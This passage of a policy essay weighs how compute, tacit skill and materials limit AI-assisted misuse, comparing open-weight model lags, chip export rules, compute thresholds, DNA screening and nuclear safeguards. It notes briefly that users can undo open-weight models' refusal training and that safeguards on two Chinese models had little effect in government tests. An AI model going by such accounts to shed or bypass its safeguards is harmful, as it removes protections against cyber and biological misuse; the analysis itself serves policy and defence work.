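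Hundreds of cards have to exchange results after every training step. For a much smaller model with 32 billion parameters, one full set of corrections at two bytes each is 64 billion bytes. A home internet connection of one gigabit per second needs about eight and a half minutes to send that, and a training run has many thousands of steps. Engineers can reduce the traffic, but this usually makes training less efficient. Data-centre chips have fast direct links that current gaming cards lack. According to an unsigned hardware analysis on the electronics site ALLPCB, the links on Nvidia's H100 chip carry roughly seven times as much data as the standard connection inside a PC. The same analysis found that chips' memory capacity doubles about every four years and their computing performance about every 2.3 years, so memory is falling further behind.

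Memory often limits running a model too. To produce each token, the chip has to read the model's active parameters from memory. Take a 32-billion-parameter model compressed to half a byte per parameter, on a gaming card that reads 1.8 trillion bytes per second:

Limit from memory: 1.8 trillion ÷ 16 billion ≈ 110 tokens per second

Limit from arithmetic: 40 trillion ÷ 64 billion ≈ 600 tokens per second

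The second line uses the usual rule of two operations per parameter per token. Doubling the card's arithmetic speed would not help someone using it alone, because memory bandwidth is the limit. Epoch AI says that bandwidth often limits AI inference in data centres too, and in November 2026 it introduced an index that rates chips by memory and communication as well as FLOP per second. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that, by this measure, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Judging hardware by FLOP alone can therefore give a wrong idea of what it can do, much as MTOPS ratings did in the 1990s.

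### A stockpile of gaming cards

A government could buy many more cards than an individual. American export controls cover the most advanced data-centre chips but largely exempt gaming cards. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, studied what China could do with a stockpile of these cards. Its paper, *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, simulated three scenarios up to 2035, which differ in how much China invests and how strictly the United States enforces its rules.

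IAPS estimates that a well-resourced effort could assemble hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards over ten years. Better policy and enforcement could cut that number to about a third. The stockpile would be enough to replicate GPT-4 quickly and, within five years, to train a model with as much compute as IAPS expected GPT-5 to use, but not enough to keep up with the leading developers.

The GPT-4 claim is easy to check against the earlier sum. If 100,000 cards each did 40 trillion useful operations per second, they would finish in:

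16,000 years ÷ 100,000 ≈ 58 days

Poor links between the cards would make training take longer than estimated. IAPS expected data-centre chips to train large models about three times as fast as gaming cards in 2025 and about five times as fast by 2035. It thought that a substantial engineering effort could manage the other practical problems. GPT-5 may have been easier to train on gaming cards than IAPS expected, because Epoch speculatively estimates that it used only about three times as much compute as GPT-4.

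IAPS forecasts that the stockpile would have at most a fifth of the computing power of China's own AI chips, and that China would have little reason to use gaming cards if its chip industry did well. A small group would probably struggle to afford 100,000 cards, which would cost $200 million at $2,000 each, not counting buildings, electricity or engineers.

### How much skill training takes

Besides chips, training a model requires engineers who can choose the design and the data, keep thousands of chips working together for weeks, and notice when a run is going wrong. Developers publish some of what they know about this, but only their staff know the rest. The dispute is about how easily computing power and skilled people can replace each other, which the first section calls the elasticity of substitution.

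DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, is the usual evidence that skill can replace a lot of compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Anson Ho, estimates that the original DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and guesses that o1, the OpenAI model that R1 nearly matched on some benchmarks, took ten times as much. Grok 4 took about 120 times the compute of DeepSeek-V3.2 and scored one point higher, which is well within the margin of error. On this reading, a company with plenty of chips but worse methods wastes most of them. Salaries also suggest that skill is scarce. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for purchasing power, and the big companies poach each other's staff.

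Ho himself favours the other reading, that compute decides who can compete at the frontier. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI together. He considers three ways in which a poorer company might make up such a gap:

- It could invent better methods. But testing an idea takes compute, and AI companies spend more of it on experiments than on final training runs. Modern language models, the scaling laws that predict their performance, and reasoning models (which work through a problem before answering) all came from OpenAI and Google, which have plenty.
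- It could copy other companies' methods. After OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, several competitors had their own within months. But rich companies can copy poor ones as well, so this doesn't do much to close the gap.
- It could train its model on the output of a better one, a process that people loosely call distillation. Ho thinks this helps most, and might save several times the compute, though probably not ten times.

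Distillation lets one company benefit from another's compute and skill without anyone explaining how the work was done. DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion tokens of R1's output to improve a set of smaller models. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and another Chinese company, Moonshot, of distilling Claude, and Ho calculates that MiniMax might have collected 100 billion tokens. But a developer can keep its best model private, and a model trained this way generally still needs its own trial-and-error training to reason well across many tasks.

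The compute gap also predicts roughly the delay that Chinese developers have had. Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's training compute, both budgets grow fivefold a year, and the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year. The requirement then falls thirtyfold a year relative to the follower's budget, and the delay is:

log 10 ÷ log 30 ≈ 0.68 years, or about eight months

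If the requirement falls threefold, the calculated lag is about ten months. Epoch AI found that since 2023 Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. The two figures match only roughly, and a tenfold gap in spending need not mean a tenfold gap for each training run. But the match leaves little of the lag for a difference in skill to explain. The calculation assumes that both sides use equally good methods, so it is consistent with the skill being necessary but spreading quickly among established companies.

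Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2025), says that some Chinese companies started building large models only after DeepSeek's success, and that many came close to the best open models within six months. DeepSeek had shown that it could be done, and had published its weights and many of its methods. MacKenzie and Spinardi similarly thought that knowing a nuclear weapon could be built would help anyone trying to rebuild one. Engineers training a model also get feedback much faster than bomb designers did.

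But these newcomers all had money, chips and experienced programmers, so their speed doesn't show much about how a group without those resources would do. Compute and tacit skill are also hard to separate, because researchers learn what works by running experiments. A company short of compute gets less practice, much as weapons designers did when their governments stopped testing. A lack of tacit skill probably delays a well-funded late starter by months, while a lack of compute can keep it from the frontier for as long as the shortage lasts.

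### Frontier performance on a home computer

A user doesn't have to train a model if someone else publishes a finished one. In its latest comparison, from August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best models of any size from 6 to 12 months earlier.

EXAONE 4.0, a Korean model with 32 billion parameters released in July 2025, scored 74 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75 percent when it was released seven months earlier. EXAONE was also within two points of o1 on two broader measures in Epoch's data.

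Epoch warns that small open models are more likely to have been tuned for particular benchmarks, so the delay in practical use may be somewhat longer. Small models also tend to lose more of some abilities than others. Ho's essay reports that DeepSeek-R1 scored 97 percent on a mathematics test, while the smallest model distilled from it, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 84 percent. On GPQA, their scores were 72 and 34 percent. OpenAI's smaller models likewise do worse on tasks that require a lot of factual recall. A home model is therefore probably further behind on obscure questions about laboratory practice than its overall score suggests.

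The delay may also have grown since 2025, as the best models have improved at long agentic tasks. In *The Desktop Frontier*, a talk in favour of running AI on one's own hardware, Osman (2026) predicted that a model running on a single 32-gigabyte card would match GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. GLM-5.2 is a large open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Its performance was close to that of closed models from early 2026, so even this enthusiast's forecast implies a delay of nearly two years for one card.

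Someone who rents computing instead has a wider choice of models, and prices are falling. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of five to ten each year for leading models, because of better algorithms, better hardware and economic forces such as competition.

### The open-weight lag

The lag between open-weight and closed models is shorter when the comparison includes open-weight models that need more than one card. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The average difference on its index was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the lag had grown slightly since October 2025, when Epoch estimated it at about three months.

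AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports cyber tests of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. On The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading cyber model even when new. AISI treats the simulated attack results as weaker evidence because it has only a few simulated networks.

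Other groups have made similar estimates. Lyptus Research estimates 5.7 months, according to The Decoder, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index in October 2026.

| What the study compared | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, early 2026 | 4 | Epoch AI |
| Cyber skills, 2025 models | 6 to 10 | AISI |
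| Cyber skills, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 | AISI |
| Cyber skills, open-weight models | 5.7 | The Decoder |
| Cyber skills, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 | Epoch AI |
| General ability on one gaming card, 2025 | 6 to 12 | Epoch AI |

All of these figures measure the time since a closed model first reached the level that an open one has now. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01) points out that the time an open model will take to reach today's best closed model is a different quantity, which has to be forecast. The two can differ when the leading models improve suddenly. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only 3.4 months old on a widely used index, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), but it scored 51 when the best closed model scored 60. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the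 most capable open-weight model on cyber tasks at its release, but significantly weaker than the strongest American models.

The unusual jump in cyber ability came in April 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI says its figures do not predict when open models will repeat it. GLM-5.3 was available by August. If Epoch counts its lag from the release date, GLM-5.3 was at about the level leading models had reached in January or February, before the jump. So as of October, a short lag didn't yet mean that anyone could download a model like Mythos Preview.

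Public estimates of the delay also change quickly. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasts this with a Moonshot model, released ten weeks later, that rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks. A model can catch up on general benchmarks and remain behind on cyberattacks, so Amodei may still have been right. Practical usefulness can lag behind benchmark scores too. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) claims that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, despite the attention it got, but that GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow.

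### After the weights are public

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the compute and expertise needed to train it no longer prevent others from using it. Anyone with suitable hardware can download the model and run it as well as its developers can, without knowing how it was made. This is the main way AI models differ from the bombs and biological weapons in the earlier cases, where newcomers still faced years of work even with good documents.

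Publishing a model also removes most of the developer's control over it. AISI explains that the developer of a closed model can monitor its use, ban users, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. The developer can do none of this for copies on other people's machines, and users can often undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. In AISI's tests, the safeguards on both Chinese models had little effect.

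The cost of running the models was not a major barrier. AISI estimates that a full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the Claude models. The best open models are still too large to run on a home computer. Epoch AI assumed racks of 72 linked chips when it modelled a commercial service for Kimi K2.6, then the top open model on its index. A single user would need far less hardware than that, but more than one gaming card.

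Defenders can download the same models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, calls this overstated because a criminal group can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. That objection seems right for organisations that are slow to repair their systems, but it is weaker for a technology company with its own security staff.

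### Biological design tools

Language models are hard to train but fairly easy to run once they are public. Biological design tools are an exception, because many of them did not need much compute to train. These tools are AI models trained on biological data to predict or propose molecules or sequences. Chemists and drug companies use them to look for new medicines and enzymes.

AlphaFold 2, the protein-structure model mentioned at the start, is among the best-known biological models. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is nearly 7,000 times less than GPT-4. On the single gaming card from the earlier calculation:

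3 × 10²¹ FLOP ÷ 4 × 10¹³ FLOP per second = 7.5 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 2.4 years

A few consumer graphics cards could train a model like AlphaFold 2 within a year if they had enough memory. University groups have long had that much computing power. A small academic team built a similar model, RoseTTAFold, within about seven months of AlphaFold 2's first results, when only an outline of the method was public. The team trained RoseTTAFold on 64 data-centre chips for four weeks, using an estimated 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP.

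RoseTTAFold was less accurate than AlphaFold 2, scoring about 80 percent on a standard measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90. Its team used roughly half as much compute and had to work out many details that Google DeepMind had not yet published, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two reduced accuracy more. The team members were specialists in the subject, and they relied on protein structures that other scientists had spent decades measuring. For a model of this kind, expertise and data are more plausible constraints on the trainer than compute, and a legal compute threshold high enough to cover only the largest language models would miss it.

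Although these tools cost little to train, their users still have to do the laboratory work needed to produce a weapon. A design tool proposes something, such as a sequence that the model predicts will have some property, and the only way to find out whether the prediction is right is to make the sequence and test it. In the ten-stage model, a better tool raises the odds of success at the design stage but doesn't change the bench work. When an experiment fails, the design itself may be at fault. The beginners in the Active Site trial didn't have this problem, because their goals were known to be achievable.

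A skilled team could work out why a design failed, and could generate several designs and discard the ones that don't work. Design tools are therefore likely to help people who have a laboratory and know how to use it much more than people who have only a computer. If language models learn to operate the tools for users, more people will be able to produce designs, but they will still have to test them.

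## Which controls on misuse follow from each constraint

A university group can train a biological design tool on a modest number of chips, so limits on chips do little to keep such tools from people who would misuse them. Screening the DNA those people would have to order may do more. Every control on misuse depends on the actor lacking something, and it achieves little if the actor already has it. The table arranges the main controls by the scarcity each depends on, and its durations are rough estimates.

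| Control | Constraint it assumes | Actors it reaches | How long it can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on AI chips | Compute | States and large companies | Until the target country makes enough good chips itself |
| Training-compute thresholds | Training compute | Leading AI developers | One to two and a half years for a given level of ability, unless legislators change the number |
| Caps on unregistered clusters | Training compute | Anyone with dozens of AI chips | Two to four years, unless the cap falls or research on efficiency stops |
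| Refusals, staged release and restricted features | Expertise, if AI supplies it | Users of closed models | Until open-weight models catch up, recently four to seven months for cyber skills |
| Keeping model weights private | Expertise, if AI supplies it | Everyone outside the developer | Until someone publishes or steals a comparable model |
| Jobs for former weapons scientists | Expertise | States and groups that recruit | About one generation of scientists |
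| Vetting of laboratory staff | Materials and facilities, for people who already have the skill | Insiders | As long as laboratories keep it up |
| Inspections, and export controls on equipment | Organisation and learning | Covert programmes | As long as governments enforce them |
| Screening of DNA orders | Materials | Individuals and small groups | As long as most suppliers screen |
| Safeguards on nuclear material | Materials | States and terrorist groups | Decades |

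### The case for controlling compute

Sastry and colleagues argue that chips are easier to control than the other inputs to AI. Data, algorithms and trained models are information and can be easily copied, whereas chips are physical objects. A supplier can refuse to sell them, and an inspector can count them and look up their speed. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips in a building that draws a great deal of power, so it is hard to hide. A few firms, and at some steps only one, dominate chip design, manufacture and the supply of chipmaking machines, so a government needs the cooperation of very few companies.

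A government could use these features to see who is training large models, influence who gets the chips, and enforce rules. In 2024, Heim and colleagues described two enforcement methods that nobody had yet built. Manufacturers could make export chips that connect at high speed to only a small number of others, which would allow ordinary work but hinder frontier training. Or a very large training run could require digital approval from several parties, much as some nuclear weapons have locks that need an authorised code.

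Several of the paper's co-authors worked at OpenAI, and Heim and colleagues say readers are right to be suspicious of that. They also think compute controls could expose private data, concentrate power in regulators or large companies, and strengthen authoritarian governments. To limit these risks, they would exempt small-scale computing, review the rules regularly, and restrict projects in advance only where the damage could be too great to compensate afterwards.

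### Thresholds in law

A compute threshold places duties on a developer once a training run passes a certain size. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the first one, at 10²⁶ operations for most models and 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Three newer laws use thresholds:

- The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. It can try to show that its model is an exception.
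- California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, uses 10²⁶. The main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish how they manage catastrophic risks.
- New York's RAISE Act also uses 10²⁶ and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that most estimates of training compute count only the final main training run, while the EU also counts work such as fine-tuning and producing synthetic data.

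Epoch AI's estimates put Grok 4, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, above both the European and American thresholds. They put GPT-4 and, more speculatively, GPT-5 above only the European one. DeepSeek-V3.2 is below both, although it scored within a point of Grok 4 on Epoch AI's index. AlphaFold 2's training compute was about a thirtieth of even the special threshold for biological models in Biden's order. Lawmakers could lower the thresholds to include such models, but the laws would then also cover many harmless ones.

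The usual objection is that the same amount of compute buys more ability every year. If the training compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor g each year, the time it takes to fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP is:

time = log 10 ÷ log g

Europe's compute threshold is a tenth of California's. If the compute needed to match a given model falls sixfold a year, then after about 1.3 years a developer could match a model that had only just crossed California's threshold while staying under Europe's. If it falls threefold a year, this would take about 2.1 years. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research in which better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, which gives 2.5 years.

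Defenders of compute thresholds reply that a threshold only selects models for testing, and that the test results should decide what happens next. Developers can estimate training compute before they start, regulators can check it afterwards, and small companies and academics avoid the burden. Heim and colleagues add that the most capable model at any time will probably still be one of the largest, so new dangers should appear first in models above the threshold. Governments and companies can then prepare defences before others catch up.

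This reply is stronger for some dangers than for others. In cybersecurity, defenders can use the newest model against attackers who have last year's, so the gap between the two matters a lot. In biology, a model that could guide someone through making a known pathogen would stay just as dangerous after better models appeared. The threshold would only delay that danger, and the delay is useful if somebody uses it to improve DNA screening or vaccines.

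### Chip export controls in late 2026

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China to limit Chinese companies' ability to develop and run frontier models. A 2023 revision exempted chips for consumer applications, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. In 2026, the government loosened the controls and then tightened them.

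The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, loosened its controls in January. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for exports to China of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips. The exporter must certify that American customers will not wait longer as a result, and that shipments to China will be at most half of the product's US sales. The buyer must screen its remote users, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips.

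From December 2025 to May 2026 the government approved 879,000 chips for Chinese companies, which had asked for 3.4 million, as The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports from congressional records. Tencent's share was 150,000. The records don't say which models Tencent applied for, but suppose they were H200s, each doing 400 trillion useful operations per second. Repeating the training of Grok 4 would take:

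5 × 10²⁶ FLOP ÷ (150,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second) ≈ 8 million seconds, or about three months

One company's approvals could therefore have covered the largest training run in Epoch AI's estimates. Far fewer chips seem to have arrived. China requires its own import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came only in August, when Chinese-made chips were already taking over the market. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* puts Nvidia's H200 sales to China at $2.4 billion in the three months to October, after which the company stopped shipping them. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips.

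The tightening came in November, with a rule on remote access. BIS (2026) describes its purpose as preventing companies from using data centres in third countries to avoid the limits on shipping chips. The rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that suppliers now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. Significant means a total processing performance above 12 million. This rating multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H200 rates about 15,800, so the limit is:

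12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

760 chips running at the speed assumed for Tencent's would do about 10²⁵ operations in a year, half as many as GPT-4's training took. The limit leaves room for a good deal of ordinary cloud computing but very little frontier training.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for some American companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates to the list. The American authorities are worried about chips being diverted. They are investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company, sent Nvidia chips on to China, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026).

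The remote-access rule may not survive a legal challenge. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had also backed a bill to give the agency authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. The House has passed that bill.

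Chip controls do not reach small groups directly. They may affect them indirectly, because several of the best open-weight models come from Chinese developers, and less compute in China could delay the next ones. The delay would probably be short. On the earlier assumptions, in which budgets grow fivefold a year and the compute required falls sixfold, halving Chinese developers' compute would set them back by:

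log 2 ÷ log 30 ≈ 0.2 years, or about two and a half months

### Caps on unregistered clusters

Some campaigners want an international limit on computing power. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that fears human extinction from superintelligent AI, published a draft treaty in November 2025. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of the computation used to train GPT-4, and supervise runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips would have to register it and accept monitoring. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the institute, suggested a stricter limit of eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

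Critics worry that such limits would apply to people who own ordinary graphics cards. A top gaming card has between a fifth and two-fifths of an H100's rated speed, depending on the type of arithmetic. Sixteen H100s therefore match about 40 to 75 gaming cards, and eight match about 20 to 40. No one's gaming PC comes close to either total, but a university laboratory or an animation studio might.

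A treaty's reach depends heavily on whether it counts only chips designed for AI or adds up the performance of all chips. Sastry and colleagues favour exempting small-scale and non-AI computing, and American export rules have largely done so. But the IAPS study found that a state could stockpile enough gaming cards to train a model like GPT-4, so exempting them completely would leave out a large amount of computing power. It seems more sensible to count large collections of any chip and ignore small collections.

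Rising efficiency is a harder problem. Suppose the treaty's purpose is to prevent a fixed level of ability, and the compute required keeps falling three- to sixfold a year. The cap would then have to fall from 16 H100s to the equivalent of a single gaming card in:

log 40 ÷ log 6 ≈ 2 years, to log 75 ÷ log 3 ≈ 4 years

To prevent this, the draft treaty would also restrict research that makes training more efficient. That restriction would be much harder to verify than a limit on data centres, since research consists largely of ideas and small experiments. A compute cap that has to last for decades therefore also requires control over expertise, which Sastry and colleagues wanted to avoid because information is so easy to copy.

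### Control over who can use a model

If AI turns a developer's computing power into expertise for its users, governments and developers can also intervene when people use the model. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and often run a second program that checks questions and answers. They can also release a model in stages, starting with a few organisations, or restrict some features to approved users, as OpenAI did with the most advanced cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra.

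The value of these controls depends on uplift. If access to a model multiplies an actor's chance of success by u, then an access control that worked perfectly would reduce the chance by:

1 − 1/u

A later analysis of the Active Site trial estimated u at 1.4 for beginners at the laboratory bench, which makes the greatest possible reduction 29 percent. It would be 62 percent at the top of the estimate's range, 2.62, and zero if models give no help. For cyberattacks, u is very large among people like the participants in the RAND study. They almost never solved the harder challenges with a chatbot's advice, but an AI agent later solved every one. Blocking the agent would remove nearly all of the danger from such people for as long as they had no other agent.

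Staged release helps most when defenders can use the extra time. Companies with early access to a model with strong cyber skills can use it to find and fix flaws in their own software before criminals have anything similar. Open-weight models have recently lagged four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, which is long enough for a software company to fix many problems, though perhaps not for a hospital with old equipment. Defenders against biological threats can do less in a few months, because new vaccines and better screening take longer.

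Publishing a model's weights ends all of these controls, so a developer deciding whether to publish has to judge what people could do with the model without its refusals. Keeping a model private protects very little if equally capable weights are already public, but publishing the first open model at a new level of ability makes a real difference to the risk. Publication also benefits researchers, who can study the model, and organisations, which can run it on private data.

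American law currently leaves this decision largely to developers. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes a January 2025 rule that would have required licences to export the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Trump administration never enforced the rule, and BIS formally removed the control on weights in November 2026. In the EU, developers of open-weight models above 10²⁵ FLOP must still assess and reduce systemic risks.

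### Scientists, staff and inspections

If the limit is skill that people learn from one another, governments can try to influence where skilled people work. In 1992 the United States, the European Community, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research. Ball and Gerber (2005), in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, surveyed 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists. About a fifth said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Scientists who had received Western grants were less willing to go.

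Scientists who considered jobs abroad would not necessarily have taken them, and Carrigan reports that the feared exodus never came, so nobody knows how many departures the grants prevented. The grants also had the drawback of helping scientists keep in practice. MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument suggests that scientists who left science altogether would have lost some of their weapons skills. Governments evidently thought that a poor, unemployed weapons scientist was the greater danger. Such programmes suit a moment when a large, known group of experts has lost its income, but they do nothing about someone who is learning alone with an AI model.

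Vetting screens people who already have the skill and work near dangerous materials. Under the US Federal Select Agent Program, staff need a security check before they can handle listed pathogens and toxins. The US has no broader federal law on biosafety and biosecurity, according to a Congressional Research Service report summarised by Legis1 (2026). Vetting costs less than most other controls because it covers a limited number of people, but it cannot predict what they will do. For example, the man the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters was an authorised researcher.

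Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants governments to disrupt learning inside covert programmes. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* argues that export controls on laboratory equipment deny a programme particular items and also make the equipment it does obtain harder to use. A covert buyer has to assemble equipment from several sources, and some of it won't work well together. The staff must do extra experiments to adapt it, which exposes gaps in their skill and can delay or end the programme. She would therefore spend more on helping countries improve weak export controls.

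She also wants inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans these weapons but has no system for checking compliance. She thinks inspections could help even if they never caught anyone. When Iraq, the Soviet Union and Aum Shinrikyo expected inspectors or police, they stopped work for a time, moved equipment and in some cases destroyed documents or stocks.

In the ten-stage example, interruptions that removed the one retry allowed at each stage would cut the team's chance of finishing from 0.66 to 0.11, even if no single attempt became harder. Real inspections would remove only some of the retries.

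Inspections have limits. Much of the equipment has ordinary uses, so an inspector may see nothing clearly illegal. Companies fear for their trade secrets, which was one reason the United States rejected a proposed inspection system in 2001. The Soviet Union continued its programme for years after joining the treaty, so interruptions may only slow a determined state. A lone individual also has no declared facility to inspect.

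Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is much more sceptical about restricting AI. She thinks governments should first study what scientists can actually do with it, where they get stuck and how they solve their problems. Brent and McKelvey's view implies that waiting for such evidence could be dangerous. The two positions are easier to reconcile for controls that a government or developer can undo. A needless refusal delays some biologists, but a developer can reverse it the next day, whereas nobody can withdraw published weights if a later trial finds large uplift.

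### DNA orders and nuclear material

Researchers routinely design a DNA sequence on a computer and order the molecule from a company. The company can screen the order by comparing it with known dangerous sequences and checking that the customer has a legitimate use for it. This control doesn't depend on what the customer knows, so even if AI supplied all the expertise a beginner lacks, anyone who needed made-to-order DNA would still have to pass the supplier's screening.

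American screening has been voluntary for most of its history. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* traces it from software that private firms developed in the mid-2000s to the first government guidance in 2010. In April 2024 the White House issued a framework that required scientists with federal life-science funding to buy only from suppliers that screened, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains. A year later President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service still could not establish whether they had done so.

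The technical standard was also changing. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, wrote on 2 October that from 13 October suppliers would have to screen for sequences with dangerous functions, as well as those that resemble entries on a government list. This is harder, and the promised guidance on how to do it had not appeared.

The new federal policy on DNA screening, like the old one, covers only buyers with federal funding. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls the policy workable for federally funded science and says that only Congress can extend it to other buyers. The Initiative is a non-profit that campaigns for controls on nuclear and biological threats, so it has long wanted such a law. A Senate bill, S. 3741, would require regulations on DNA synthesis within a year of enactment,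 according to a summary by Congress Docket. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the session ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

Much of the industry supports a legal requirement to screen orders and keep records. GEN's *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* says that many of the largest suppliers already do both voluntarily. It calls for every supplier to keep records so that investigators can trace a dangerous order to its source, and argues that this would also deter people from placing one. Suppliers that screen also have a commercial interest in the requirement, because their competitors can currently avoid the expense.

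A national law has less effect if buyers can order from abroad. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks the size of the American market could help, because foreign suppliers would have to screen to sell there. The UK, the EU and New Zealand are working on similar measures. She also warns that large companies might shape the rules to suit themselves, and that the rules must keep up with the technology.

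Nuclear material is an even better target for controls, because it is scarce and has few ordinary uses. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks countries' declared stocks against their accounts, using seals, cameras and inspections. After Iraq's secret programme came to light in 1991, many states agreed to give inspectors wider access. Each state is responsible for protecting its own material from theft.

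Safeguards on fissile material are probably the strongest control in the table against terrorist groups. These groups have no realistic prospect of producing the material, and they can't build a nuclear weapon without it, whatever their skill or computing power. Safeguards are weaker against states. Kemp found that most states could build basic centrifuges on their own, and a government can also leave the safeguards system, as North Korea did in 2003. Inspections may still give other countries some warning.

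Sastry and colleagues compare compute with uranium in an appendix. Both are physical and hard to produce, but controls on compute lose effectiveness faster. Physics sets a minimum amount of fissile material for a bomb, however good the design. The compute needed for a given AI ability has been falling severalfold each year, and no known minimum is close to current levels.

### Costs to legitimate users

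The draft treaty would be by far the most restrictive of these controls, because it would stop nearly all current frontier development, along with its benefits. People who think superintelligence would probably kill everyone may accept that loss, but someone worried only about terrorism has less restrictive options.

Chip export controls cost sellers a lot of money. Chinese companies asked for about 2.5 million more chips than the American government approved. At $30,000 each, those chips would have brought in roughly $75 billion, although applicants may have asked for more than they expected to get, and China might have blocked many of the imports. Customers in Malaysia or Brazil may also have to wait for licences, even if they have no connection with China. Thresholds cost much less because they apply to a few very large companies, for which testing and paperwork add little to the price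 of training a model.

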